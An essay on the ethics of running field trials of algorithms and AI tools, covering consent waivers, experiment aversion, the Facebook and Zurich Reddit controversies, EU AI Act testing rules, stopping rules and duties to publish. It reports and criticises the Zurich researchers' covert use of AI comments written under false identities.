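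There may be equipoise about whom to pay, because experts could reasonably disagree about that even if they agree that paying someone is worthwhile. There is already good evidence that such payments help people who ask for them. Vajiac and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which callers were 76% less likely to become homeless within six months if money happened to be available when they phoned. But it isn't clear that money would do as much for the people the model selects. They are far more likely than other tenants to have been homeless before or to have had a recent mental health crisis, and they may need more than their rent paid.

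The researchers consider copying the Chicago method because it takes nothing from anyone. But it covers only people who phone, and about two-thirds of those who become homeless never apply. They could also leave applicants' payments alone and hold a lottery only among the people the model selects. That would avoid breaking applicants' expectations, but the county would have to fund it.

The case for serving the neediest is that a lottery would leave some people homeless who would have kept their homes if the payments had gone to those at highest risk. Suppose the model identifies 200 tenants a month, 100 with a 20% risk of homelessness and 100 with a 10% risk. A payment halves a tenant's risk, and there is money for 100 payments. The table shows the harm expected under each rule in a trial long enough to have a little over 80% power.

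| Who gets paid | Cases of homelessness prevented per month | Length of trial | Extra cases during trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 at higher risk | 10 | No estimate possible | 0 |
| 80% of the higher-risk group, 20% of the other | 9 | 5 months | 5 |
| Half of each group | 7.5 | 3 months | 7 or 8 |

The even lottery is quicker but leaves more people homeless. If the payments did not help these tenants, though, neither lottery would have caused anyone to lose a home, and the county could spend the money on something that works. The county would not learn whether the payments help if it always served the highest-risk group.

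Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, provide a method for choosing the odds. A planner states how much it matters to reach each person, and the method finds the chances of a payment that give the most precise estimate while meeting a minimum standard of targeting. In tests on Allegheny County data, it was often possible to keep 90% of the best achievable targeting and need less than twice the sample of an even lottery. (For programmes with waiting lists, Lee and colleagues randomise the queue instead.)

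Unequal odds are easier to defend than either extreme while nobody knows whether the money helps these tenants. Who counts as "neediest" also depends on the model. It identified 55% of the people who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. Yet over 80% of the people the county was helping in one period had never been homeless. Giving the money to those the model ranks as neediest would therefore move it away from people who have never been homeless, whose risk the model can barely detect.

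The trial may not happen in this form. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the county initially tried predicting homelessness at the point of eviction. Los Angeles County has gone further with its own homelessness prevention programme, and NACo, the US association of counties, reported that results from a randomised trial were due in 2026.

### Do people object to being experimented on?

A county might avoid a trial because it expects a public outcry. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested whether people object to such experiments in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that the director had it printed on doctors' badges, others that the director put it on posters, and others that the director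 ran an experiment to compare the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average ratings were 3.9 for badges, 4.4 for posters and 2.7 for the experiment.

The researchers found the same pattern in six of seven other subjects, including self-driving cars and teachers' wellbeing, but not for basic income. About 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked for consent there either.

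Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offer a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. If 10% of people dislike badges and another 10% dislike posters, 20% will dislike an experiment that uses both, even if none of them minds experiments. The experiment's rating should therefore be compared with the rating each person gives the policy they like least. In seven of the scenarios, they estimated that this policy would average 3.44, while the experiment was rated 3.48. They had to estimate the first figure because each person in the original studies had rated only one option. They also argue that the hospital scenario is misleading, because only the description of the experiment reveals that the director is holding back a possible safeguard.

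In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues dealt with the statistical problem by asking each person to rate both policies and the experiment. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of clinicians and laypeople rated the experiment below their least-preferred policy. Aversion was lowest for trials of Covid-19 drugs and vaccines, where nobody could assume that experts already knew the answer.

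Wording also affects whether studies find experiment aversion. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies and found it only when they copied an original study exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the other six studies changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which change mattered.

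People who disapprove of an experiment may still choose it when they have to decide. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of one group thought an experiment was morally the best option. But 72% of a second group and 67% of 75 policy experts chose the experiment when their choice could decide what happened to 200 real households. The second group and the experts might later earn money by predicting the experiment's results, which gave them a personal reason to want it run.

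Together, the studies suggest that some people object to experiments as such, but the objection depends on the setting and often gives way when information is useful. They are a poor guide to how a tenant facing eviction would feel about a lottery for rent money, because the people answering had nothing to lose.

### When may a committee waive consent?

Informed consent means that people learn what a study involves, including its risks, and can refuse or leave without penalty. In a trial of an algorithm, they would need to know what data the software uses, who makes the final decision, and that whether the software affects them depends on chance.

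In the United States, the main federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, allow an ethics committee to waive consent if the study meets these conditions:

- The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use anonymous data instead.
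- The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare.
- Researchers tell people about the study afterwards where appropriate.

The stronger argument for treating consent as impracticable is that asking for it would bias the results; inconvenience alone is not enough. Suppose a hospital wants to know how an alert affects all its emergency patients, but only those well enough to read a form can agree. The trial would then leave out the patients for whom the alert might matter most. Vogt and colleagues say that committees customarily waive consent for low-risk trials in such circumstances.

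Risk is hard to judge in advance. Wilson and colleagues ran their kidney alert trial under a waiver of consent, which was reasonable for a pop-up that repeated a blood test result. They then found more deaths in the alert arm at two hospitals. Chance or some other cause may explain the difference, but the fact that an algorithm only gives advice does not show that its risk is minimal.

A separate provision covers research on public benefit programmes that state or local officials run or approve. It lets a committee waive consent if the research would otherwise be impracticable, even when the risk is more than minimal. It could therefore permit a county to run a rental-assistance lottery without the tenants' agreement. The county would still have good reason to publish the lottery's rules and offer a way to appeal, since losing a home is a serious harm.

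Some trials ask for consent after assignment, and only from people offered the new treatment. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, a survey of the public, found that most people considered this acceptable, although fewer felt comfortable with it. The method suits a chatbot, which people can decline, but would not suit an alert that a doctor sees before the patient knows about it.

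Ordinary practice often faces looser rules than research. *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* notes, as others have, the irony that a doctor needs research consent to find out whether an unproven treatment works, but not to use it. Meyer and colleagues add that hospitals often class studies like the checklist experiment as quality improvement, which the federal rules do not cover.

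### Who must agree when a clinician is assigned?

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinical officers were assigned at random, but the software could change their patients' treatment. Binik and colleagues note that when an intervention targets health workers, those workers are research subjects, but it is unclear whether their patients must also be considered subjects.

Under the Ottawa Statement, an international group's 2012 guidance on cluster trials, people are research participants if they are the intended recipients of an intervention, if researchers directly manipulate their environment, or if researchers collect data by interacting with them or obtaining identifiable private information about them. Participants must consent unless a committee grants a waiver, which it may do only if the study would be infeasible without one and poses no more than minimal risk. The same rule applies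 to health workers who are participants. A hospital manager can allow a trial to take place but cannot consent on behalf of staff or patients.

By this test, a trial that sends doctors a general lesson and analyses anonymous records might need only the doctors' consent. AI Consult used each patient's record to generate comments on that patient's care, and researchers telephoned patients afterwards, so the patients clearly counted as research participants. The Kenyan researchers asked for their consent.

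Patients may have little choice about whether the software is used in their care. If a clinician uses it for everyone, a patient who objects can keep their data out of the study but may have to see someone else to avoid the software. Researchers should ask about data sharing and treatment separately, because a patient who agrees to share data has not necessarily agreed to the treatment.

It is also debatable whether patients need to know about the software outside a trial. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by giving clinicians and others a way to avoid accountability when they misuse a system. This is a fair warning against using a patient's signature to shift blame. The argument is weaker against telling people about a trial, which is run because the benefit is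 uncertain.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread online. The software left out some positive posts by users' friends in one part of the experiment and some negative posts in the other. Each part had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers, from Facebook and Cornell University, then counted emotional words in what the users wrote.

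The paper, published in June 2014, reported very small effects. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Word counts are a weak measure of mood, and an average cannot show whether a few vulnerable people felt much worse.

Facebook did not ask users whether they agreed to take part. The researchers argued in their paper that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, although most would not have expected that policy to cover an attempt to alter their mood. Cornell's ethics committee decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the university's researchers had seen only the results. The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook because it was a private company using its own money.

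After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. It did not retract the paper. Facebook announced a stricter internal review process later that year.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For one kind, a second model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts so that the reply could be tailored to them. Some replies used invented identities, including those of a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed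 AI comments.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the plans and called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators said that the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

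The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators complained and made the study public in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their paper.

The researchers argued that the risks were low, that a person had checked every comment, and that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic. But they could have recruited volunteers and told them that some replies might come from AI, or had people judge AI replies to old posts. Using false identities is even harder to defend, because it meant deceiving people about someone's suffering to win an argument.

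The design also made the study less informative than it could have been. In a draft, the researchers reported that AI replies changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, but they had not randomly assigned any posts to human replies. Other users chose which posts to answer, which could have biased the comparison. Whether a study that can't answer its question is ethical depends on its social value.

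### Are routine company experiments different?

Online companies constantly test changes on users, usually without asking them. The best defence of this practice is that users have no more say when a company introduces a change for everyone. If both versions are acceptable and nobody knows which is better, giving each to half the users imposes nothing worse on them than choosing either version for everyone would, and the company learns from the comparison. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, concludes that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

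The defence partly applies to Facebook. Its software was already choosing which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their mood, and the company could have continued without studying those effects. But the defence works only if each version would be acceptable as a permanent policy, and deliberately hiding friends' good news to see whether people become gloomier is not obviously acceptable. Dietvorst and colleagues make the same point about OkCupid, a dating site that misled users about how well they matched. People disliked being misled in the experiment and would also have disliked it as a policy for everyone.

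A stronger criticism is that companies choose which outcomes to measure. If a company measures only time on the site, it may adopt a ranking that makes some users lonelier. Equipoise is uncertainty about which option is better for participants, so a company that is unsure only about its revenue does not have it. Users also cannot weigh up or avoid a test they do not know about, and the company may never publish a result that shows harm.

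Asking for consent to every change of font would be pointless. A sensible rule would let companies run ordinary tests if they would be willing to defend either version publicly as a permanent policy. It would require independent review when a test tries to change health, mood or political beliefs, targets vulnerable people or uses deception. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests that researchers running sensitive experiments use a platform they control, so that they can ask for consent beforehand or explain the study afterwards.

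### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for testing some high-risk systems on people before the systems go on the market. It covers systems in areas such as education, employment, policing and access to public benefits, when developers test them in real conditions outside a supervised "sandbox". Medical devices have their own rules.

The developer must register the test, submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved where national law allows this. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, vulnerable people must have suitable protection, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The developer must report serious incidents, and then fix the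 problem at once or suspend the test.

Article 61 requires freely given informed consent before the test. People must be told its purpose, conditions and expected length, how to withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. The developer must date and document the consent and give each person a copy. People can leave at any time and ask for their data to be deleted. The only exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would prevent the test. In that case the test must not negatively affect people, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards.

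These rules are stricter than the American ones because they contain no general waiver for low-risk studies. A European county that tested a new model for allocating rent money would probably need each tenant's consent. The time limit would also rule out a test as long as the Dane County bail trial, which assigned cases for about 30 months. But Article 60 applies only before a system is on the market or in service, so researchers could run a longer trial of an approved product under other research and data protection laws.

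Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter, but did not propose a later date for these two articles. Lawmakers were still negotiating changes in 2026, so anyone planning a test should check the latest consolidated text.

### When should a trial stop?

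Equipoise can end during a trial, so researchers often appoint a data monitoring committee, independent of the research team, to examine results as they arrive. Binik and colleagues note that cluster trials traditionally did not have this monitoring, partly because people assumed the interventions were harmless. In a trial of an algorithm, the committee should also be independent of the algorithm's developer.

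Binik and colleagues hold that researchers must stop a trial when there is significant and serious harm, but not when there is an early sign of benefit. Early leads often disappear, and a trial that stops too soon may not convince anyone to change what they do. Some other writers hold that researchers must stop as soon as either arm looks better.

Because repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive, committees often use strict thresholds at first and relax them later. The table uses the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common choice, for a trial with five checks. Suppose an algorithm raises the death rate from 2% to 3%.

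| Patients per arm so far | Expected z-score | Strict threshold | Looser threshold for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 4.56 | 1.96 |
| 2,000 | 2.03 | 3.23 | 1.96 |
| 3,000 | 2.48 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| 4,000 | 2.87 | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| 5,000 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

With the looser threshold, the expected result would stop the trial after 2,000 patients per arm, when the algorithm had caused about 20 deaths, whereas with the strict threshold the trial would continue to 4,000 per arm and about 40 deaths. The looser threshold would also mistakenly stop about 7% of trials of a harmless algorithm, which seems acceptable when the outcome is death.

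The strict threshold makes more sense for stopping a trial because of benefit. If the algorithm instead lowered the death rate from 3% to 2%, the trial could stop after 2,000 patients per arm only if the observed reduction were at least 1.6 percentage points, which would exaggerate the true reduction of one point.

A statistical rule is not enough, because some outcomes are known too late. A child protection trial that relies on hospital records may not detect harm for months. The committee also needs quicker signals, such as missed alerts, software faults and complaints from staff. It should look at results by site, since the excess deaths at two hospitals in the kidney alert trial were not visible in the overall figures. Checking each site separately will produce more false alarms, so the committee might respond to an alarm at one site by suspending the software there and investigating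 before ending the whole trial.

Switching off the software does not undo what it has already done. If a faulty score led a county to refuse a tenant's rent payment, staff need a record of that decision to find the tenant and review the case.

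## Do researchers owe it to participants to learn as much as possible?

A trial can have equipoise, consent and careful monitoring and still contribute nothing to scientific knowledge because it is too small, it measures the wrong outcome or the researchers never publish the results. Wilder and Zhou argue that because field experiments directly affect participants, researchers have a duty to design and analyse them so that participants' contributions produce "the maximum scientific benefit for society as a whole".

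Wilder and Zhou state the argument briefly. Written out in full, it might run as follows:

1. A field experiment affects its participants' lives.
2. Researchers run it at least partly to gain knowledge that will help other people.
3. How much they learn depends on the design and analysis, which they control.
4. People who affect others for the sake of a benefit to society should not waste what those others contribute.
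5. Therefore, researchers must design and analyse the experiment so that it yields the greatest scientific benefit to society.

The first three premises are true of most of these trials. The fourth is plausible but supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the last line. Researchers who answer an important question with a sound trial of 10,000 people have not wasted anyone's contribution, even if a trial of 20,000 would have given a more precise answer.

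### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than trials of AI. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 requires an experiment to "yield fruitful results for the good of society", as *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* notes. In 1987 Freedman, who also proposed clinical equipoise, argued that scientific validity is an ethical requirement as well as a technical one. A study that cannot answer its question produces no knowledge that could justify what participants go through.

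Emanuel, Wendler and Grady made validity one of seven requirements in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000). The others are social value, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, independent review, informed consent and respect for participants. They hold that consent is never sufficient, so a badly designed trial is unethical even if patients agree to join it.

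Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin applied this reasoning to sample size in *The continuing unethical conduct of underpowered clinical trials* (2002). In 2019, Zarin, Goodman and Kimmelman widened the criticism from small trials to "uninformative" ones. Prowse, Brazzelli and colleagues summarise Zarin and colleagues' five conditions for an informative trial in *International Stakeholder Guidance for Improving Informativeness of Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026). The trial must address an important question, have a design that can answer it, and have a realistic plan for recruiting enough people. Researchers must conduct and analyse it soundly, and report it promptly and in full.

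A trial must meet all five conditions to be informative. If four in five trials met each condition, independently of the others, only about a third would meet all five. Hutchinson et al. (2022) point out that uninformative trials also do harm by misleading people about the benefits of taking part and drawing them away from better research.

Trials of digital tools for mental health are often less informative than they could be. *An assessment of the informativeness of clinical trials in digital mental health* (O'Dea, Rooke and colleagues, 2025) checked 152 recent trials against 17 indicators. The average trial met 8.9, and only eight trials met all 17. Almost every trial specified its outcomes clearly, but only 30% had evident arrangements for reporting results fully and on time. The assessors used only public documents, and for half of the trials they found nothing but a registry entry.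 Some trials may therefore have been better than they looked, although the assessors also counted an indicator as met when a trial only partly addressed it.

Principle 21 of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, now states that rigorous design and execution are essential to avoid research waste. White and Barnett (2025) welcome this revision in *Appropriate statistical methods are necessary for ethical medical research*. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) are closer to Wilder and Zhou's wording, since they require researchers, sponsors and ethics committees to "maximize" a study's potential benefits.

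### Why would researchers owe this to anyone?

One ground for the duty is that the knowledge justifies the risk. Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, proposes treating this as a literal ratio:

risk-benefit ratio = expected net harm to participants / expected net benefit to everyone else

Suppose 1,000 participants in a trial lose an average of one day of good health each, or 1,000 days in all. A useful result would save future patients 100,000 days, and a well-designed trial has a 5% chance of producing one. The expected benefit is 5,000 days, so the ratio of the participants' loss to the expected benefit is 0.2. If the researchers choose a poor outcome measure and the chance falls to 0.5%, the expected benefit is 500 days and the ratio is 2. Steel argues that ethics committees should require a ratio of 1 or less, so they would reject the second trial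 even though its participants face the same risk.

A second ground for this duty is honesty. Researchers often tell volunteers that taking part will help to advance knowledge. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) cites the view that researchers who do not report their results break an implied contract with participants. But researchers could keep their word by promising less. If they told volunteers that a trial was too small to be useful, those who joined would not have been misled, but the trial would still be useless. This supports the claim in *Poor Social Value of Clinical Research* (van der Graaf and London, 2025) that low social value is not a problem of consent.

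The third ground is that trials use up public resources, including money, staff time and the opportunity to randomise. A county introduces a new system only once, and when every office has it, there is no control group left. London and Kimmelman (2019), in *Clinical Trial Portfolios*, stress how many people depend on the evidence, from regulators and health systems to clinicians and patients.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer doubts that such arguments work. In *The Social Value Requirement Reconsidered* (2014), he argues that concern for public funds has little bearing on commercial research, and that a study without social value need not exploit people who benefit from taking part. METR, for example, paid its programmers $150 an hour. If it had never published its results, it would have wasted an opportunity to learn, but it is hard to see how it would have exploited the programmers.

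### When nobody agreed, or nobody faced any risk

The three grounds apply to different trials:

| Trial | Justifying risk | Honouring what people were told | Not wasting a public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers try a new chatbot for depression | Applies | Applies | Applies if the trial uses public money or services |
| A hospital tests an alert under a waiver of consent | Applies more strongly | Does not apply | Applies |
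| Volunteers compare two chatbots they already use | Hardly applies | Applies | Applies if the trial uses public money or services |
| A company tests two acceptable page layouts without telling users | Hardly applies | Does not apply | Hardly applies |

When participants have not consented, researchers cannot appeal to a promise, but they have more need to justify the risk because participants did not choose to accept it. Some guidelines reflect this. According to *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, several allow a waiver of consent only if the research has important social value, and all those examined require minimal risk. Steel's threshold of 1 would be too lenient here because it depends on informed adults choosing freely.

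When a trial adds no risk and involves no promise, any remaining duty to learn as much as possible is to the public rather than to participants. That duty is weak when a shop tests page layouts on its website, but stronger when a platform tests whether a new feed makes teenagers lonelier, because parents, schools and other companies could use the answer. The deaths in the kidney alert trial suggest that researchers should be slow to assume a trial adds no risk.

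### Is "maximum" too demanding?

Taken literally, a duty to learn as much as possible would never end, because researchers could always learn more from a larger trial. But each extra participant bears some burden, and the money spent on enlarging the trial could pay for a different one.

Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, defend a more modest rule. They accept that full maximisation may be too onerous, but hold that researchers should adopt feasible improvements they have identified. In their example, a team is about to start a sound trial when someone discovers a way to give the treatment with far fewer nurses, without lowering quality or raising costs. The original plan was ethical when the team wrote it, but keeping it without a good reason would now be wrong because the community needs those nurses.

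Many improvements to trials of algorithms take little extra work. Researchers can save the algorithm's output for the control arm, record which version they used, and choose the estimator that gives the most precise results from the same participants, provided its assumptions hold.

Steel's distinction between a good study and the best available study also helps to interpret "maximum". A researcher with a family connection to a rare disease may study it even if a trial on heart disease would help more people, but must still run the chosen trial well. On this reading, "maximum" applies to how researchers carry out a trial and does not oblige them to pick the most valuable question.

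### When learning more would burden participants

Some improvements to a study place a burden on participants. Steel and Wendler acknowledge that extra blood tests and scans can make a study riskier as well as more valuable. In trials of algorithms, the burden is more often another questionnaire, a recorded consultation or a link to someone's medical records.

Researchers can often get most of the information by asking fewer people. A ten-minute survey of 10,000 participants takes nearly 1,700 hours of their time and estimates a percentage to within about one point. Surveying a random 1,000 of them takes about 170 hours and is accurate to within about three points. If three points is accurate enough for the decision, the other 1,500 hours are hard to justify.

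A related question is whether researchers may require participants to let others reuse their data. The US Office for Human Research Protections has ruled that a trial offering possible medical benefit may not require participants to give leftover samples, such as blood, for unspecified future research, because this would be coercive. Steel and Wendler disagree. They argue that a host may ask a friend to bring wine to dinner, because the friend has no right to the meal, but a charity running a government-funded kitchen may not ask this of people entitled to eat there. In their view, people likewise have no right to join a trial, so researchers may set such a condition if it serves the ethical aims of research.

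The same reasoning gives a different answer in some public services. A volunteer has no right to try an experimental chatbot, so researchers may make data sharing a condition. But a tenant who qualifies for rental assistance is like someone who qualifies for the kitchen's meals, so a county should not make the assistance depend on sharing data, however useful the data would be.

### Whose interests come first?

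A more basic objection is that the duty puts science ahead of the people in the trial. *Ethical care requires pragmatic care research to guide medical practice under uncertainty* argues that clinicians should design trials mainly in patients' medical interests and treat information as a secondary goal. It says that most patients join because they assume the trial is good for them, even when researchers tell them otherwise. It also warns that pressure to be informative leads researchers to ask easy questions and pick the patients most likely to show a clear effect.

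The warning about easy questions is sound but compatible with Zarin and colleagues' conditions. A trial of an easy question in unusually suitable patients fails their first condition if the answer will not help anyone make an important decision.

In the rental-assistance example, an even lottery would have given a quicker answer but left more people homeless during the trial. A duty to learn as much as possible would favour the even lottery if it ignored that harm. Researchers should therefore settle the protections first, including a limit on the risk to any one person, and then learn as much as they can within them. Steel's account has a similar order, because the ratio cannot justify a risk that is too high for an individual.

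Putting participants' interests first in every respect would rule out some fair trials. A lottery for 50 reminder calls does nothing for the patients who are not called, but it is fair if there is no money for more calls. Adaptive designs, which shift people towards the arm that seems better, are meant to serve both participants and science. But Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* that these designs can raise costs, complicate the analysis and create new ethical problems.

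### Can a small trial be worth running?

CTSpedia, a reference site for clinical researchers, describes an old dispute about whether small studies are ethical. One side holds that a study with too few people may be "scientifically useless, and hence unethical". In 1997, Edwards and colleagues replied that "imprecise results are better than no results at all", because later researchers can combine the results of small trials if they can get them.

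Combining small trials can reveal a benefit that each would probably miss alone. Suppose an algorithm cuts the rate of emergency admissions from 2.0% to 1.5%, and 11 clinics each test it on 1,000 people per arm. Each trial has a 13% chance of detecting the benefit, but together they have about an 80% chance.

Published trials can mislead readers if clinics publish selectively. Suppose the algorithm does nothing, and clinics publish only if the algorithm arm happened to do better. Five or six trials would appear, with an average fall of about half a percentage point. That is the same as the benefit of the algorithm that works, so a reader who saw only the published trials could not tell the two algorithms apart.

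Halpern and colleagues therefore accept underpowered trials in only two situations. One is when the disease is rare and the researchers have explicit plans to combine their results with those of similar trials. The other is when the trial is an early test of a drug or device and is large enough for some defined purpose other than comparing treatments. In both situations, researchers must tell people that taking part may help future patients only indirectly.

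Pilots of algorithms can meet the second condition. If half of 50 clinicians open a new program, researchers know the rate of use to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to decide whether to redesign the program's screen. Steel and Wendler add that an early trial gets most of its value from the later trials it makes possible, so a tenth pilot of a similar chatbot, with no larger trial planned, is worth less than the first.

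The first condition seems too strict for algorithms, because a single site may have few eligible people even when the problem being studied is common. A small county, for example, may have only 200 eligible families a year. If several counties agree beforehand on the outcome, the comparison and how they will use the software, each has a good reason to run a small trial, because the results can be analysed together. They also have to agree to publish whatever they find.

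Researchers can also satisfy a rule based on power by assuming a large effect. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but too few to detect the smaller benefit that was more likely. Ethics committees should therefore ask researchers to justify the effect size they assume. Readers still learned a lot from the Kenyan trial, because it measured the earlier steps precisely and the researchers published the main result even though it was inconclusive.

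### Publishing results that disappoint

Researchers owe it to participants to at least publish their results, but many don't. Maru and colleagues identified 74 randomised trials involving AI or machine learning that were listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry, and had finished before 2021. Only 27 (36.5%) had reported results within three years, on the registry or in a journal.

The true share of trials with published results is probably higher than Maru and colleagues found, because they searched for articles that gave the trial's registration number and mentioned AI, and they did not count preprints. They also did not compare favourable and unfavourable results, so their figures cannot show that researchers hid disappointing ones. But an unpublished trial is a loss whatever its results. If Wilson and colleagues had not published their kidney alert trial, other hospitals could have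 installed the same pop-up without knowing about the deaths.

Delay matters more for software than for most drugs, because a developer may well have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Among studies that reported results, the median wait was 407 days for a journal article and 505 days for a registry entry. Researchers can post a short summary as soon as they finish the planned analysis, giving the model version, the main result and its confidence interval, and write the full article later.

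### Sharing data without exposing people

Other researchers can learn things from a trial that the original team did not look for. Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed the mMitra trial with a more precise method, and Shao and colleagues used data from 50 trials to measure how much covariate adjustment helps. Chen and Oberst's method for judging an updated model requires each participant's data, the algorithm's output and the outcome.

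Removing names does not make such data safe. Suppose a child protection trial covers 3,000 families, and the file gives the mother's year of birth (30 possible values), the neighbourhood (40) and the number of children (5), which makes 6,000 combinations. If families were spread evenly among them, about 60% would have a combination no other family in the file shared. A neighbour who knew those three facts about one of those families could find its record and read its history with the agency.

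If the file gives only the decade of birth, one of four districts and whether there are more than two children, there are 24 combinations, averaging 125 families each. The data are then safer but less useful. For sensitive trials, researchers can publish tables of counts and let approved analysts work with the full records on a secure computer. Tables alone can be valuable, since the counts that Imai and colleagues published for the bail trial are enough to estimate the change in the judge's errors.

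Researchers need to plan for later studies of a trial's data before the trial begins. *Concordance with SPIRIT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomized controlled trial protocols*, a review of planned AI trials in cancer care, found gaps in how researchers would obtain consent for such studies. It recommends asking participants at the start about specific kinds of reuse.

### Telling participants what happened

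Participants should not have to search journals to find out what the researchers learned. One investigator told Prowse and colleagues that having to do this as a participant would be maddening. A page of plain language is usually enough, and it should cover both the findings and what the trial could not establish.

Researchers need to take more care when the results are bad news. *Consent revisited* describes how women reacted when they were told the long-term results of ORACLE, a trial of antibiotics in pregnancy. The drugs had seemed familiar and safe, but the follow-up linked them to a risk of harm in some children. Most of the women still felt that they had been right to take part, but some came to question their decision and the ethics of the people running the trial. Such reactions are a reason to let people choose whether to receive results and to give them someone to talk to, but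 not a good reason to withhold the results, since a family may need to know about a possible harm.

People who never knew they were in a trial are harder to inform. A letter about a child protection algorithm could frighten a family, or reveal the agency's involvement to someone else in the home. A public notice with a telephone number would be safer if the trial found no harm overall. If it found a serious harm that someone can still treat or put right, staff should directly contact the people affected.

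### Keeping, changing or withdrawing the system

A published result does little good if the organisation ignores it. Before the researchers had finished collecting outcomes, Dane County decided to use the risk assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. The county may have had good practical reasons, but it could not have based the decision on the trial's final results.

Organisations can avoid this by agreeing in advance what they will do. For example, managers might decide that a system is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 0.5 emergency admissions per 100 patients.

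| 95% confidence interval, admissions per 100 patients | What it means | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.4 fewer | The benefit is large enough | Keep the system and offer it to the control arm |
| 0.3 fewer to 0.2 more | A large enough benefit is very unlikely | Withdraw it, or change it and test again |
| 0.9 fewer to 0.4 more | The trial has not settled the question | Extend the trial, or limit use until there is more evidence |
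| 0.2 to 1.0 more | The system probably does harm | Withdraw it and find the people it affected |

The kidney alert belongs in the second row because its trial ruled out the benefit that Wilson and colleagues had required. AI Consult belongs in the third row.

Withdrawing a system can hurt people who have come to rely on it. Someone who has used a chatbot for depression every day for ten weeks should not find on the last day that it has disappeared. The review of cancer protocols found that plans for care after the trial were often incomplete too. It notes that this care includes moving people to suitable services as well as arranging access to what the trial tested.

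### Who could enforce the duty?

Laws can require publication, but they need enforcement. Healio's *Unpublished clinical trial results a violation of the covenant with participants* (2020) reports on 4,209 trials of all kinds that US law required to post results by September 2019. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and only 64% posted results at all. The share that met the deadline did not improve over the 18 months the researchers studied.

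Ethics committees can stop a bad trial before anyone joins it. In *An Argument for Fewer Clinical Trials*, Borgerson (2016) argues that they should use the social value requirement to reduce the amount of poor research. Steel thinks they should judge only whether a study is good enough and let funders choose between good studies. That division makes sense because a committee that rejects a proposal cannot give the money to a better one.

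Funders can also intervene while a design is still easy to change. When Prowse and colleagues asked 55 people who run, fund or oversee trials what single change would help most, 24 chose something related to design. Many wanted an extra check of the design after peer review but before the funder commits money. One South African funder pays up to half of a grant at the start and the rest as the team reaches agreed milestones. These are opinions from people with an interest in the subject, and the interviews cannot show that any of the measures works.

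Machine learning conferences have less power over design, because reviewers usually see a paper after the trial has ended. But conferences can still change what kind of work researchers expect to be rewarded. Wilder and Zhou complain that the field prizes new methods and deployment, so a researcher who spends two years on a rigorous trial of a standard model may get little recognition. They want conferences to value such work and to adopt guidelines for field experiments.

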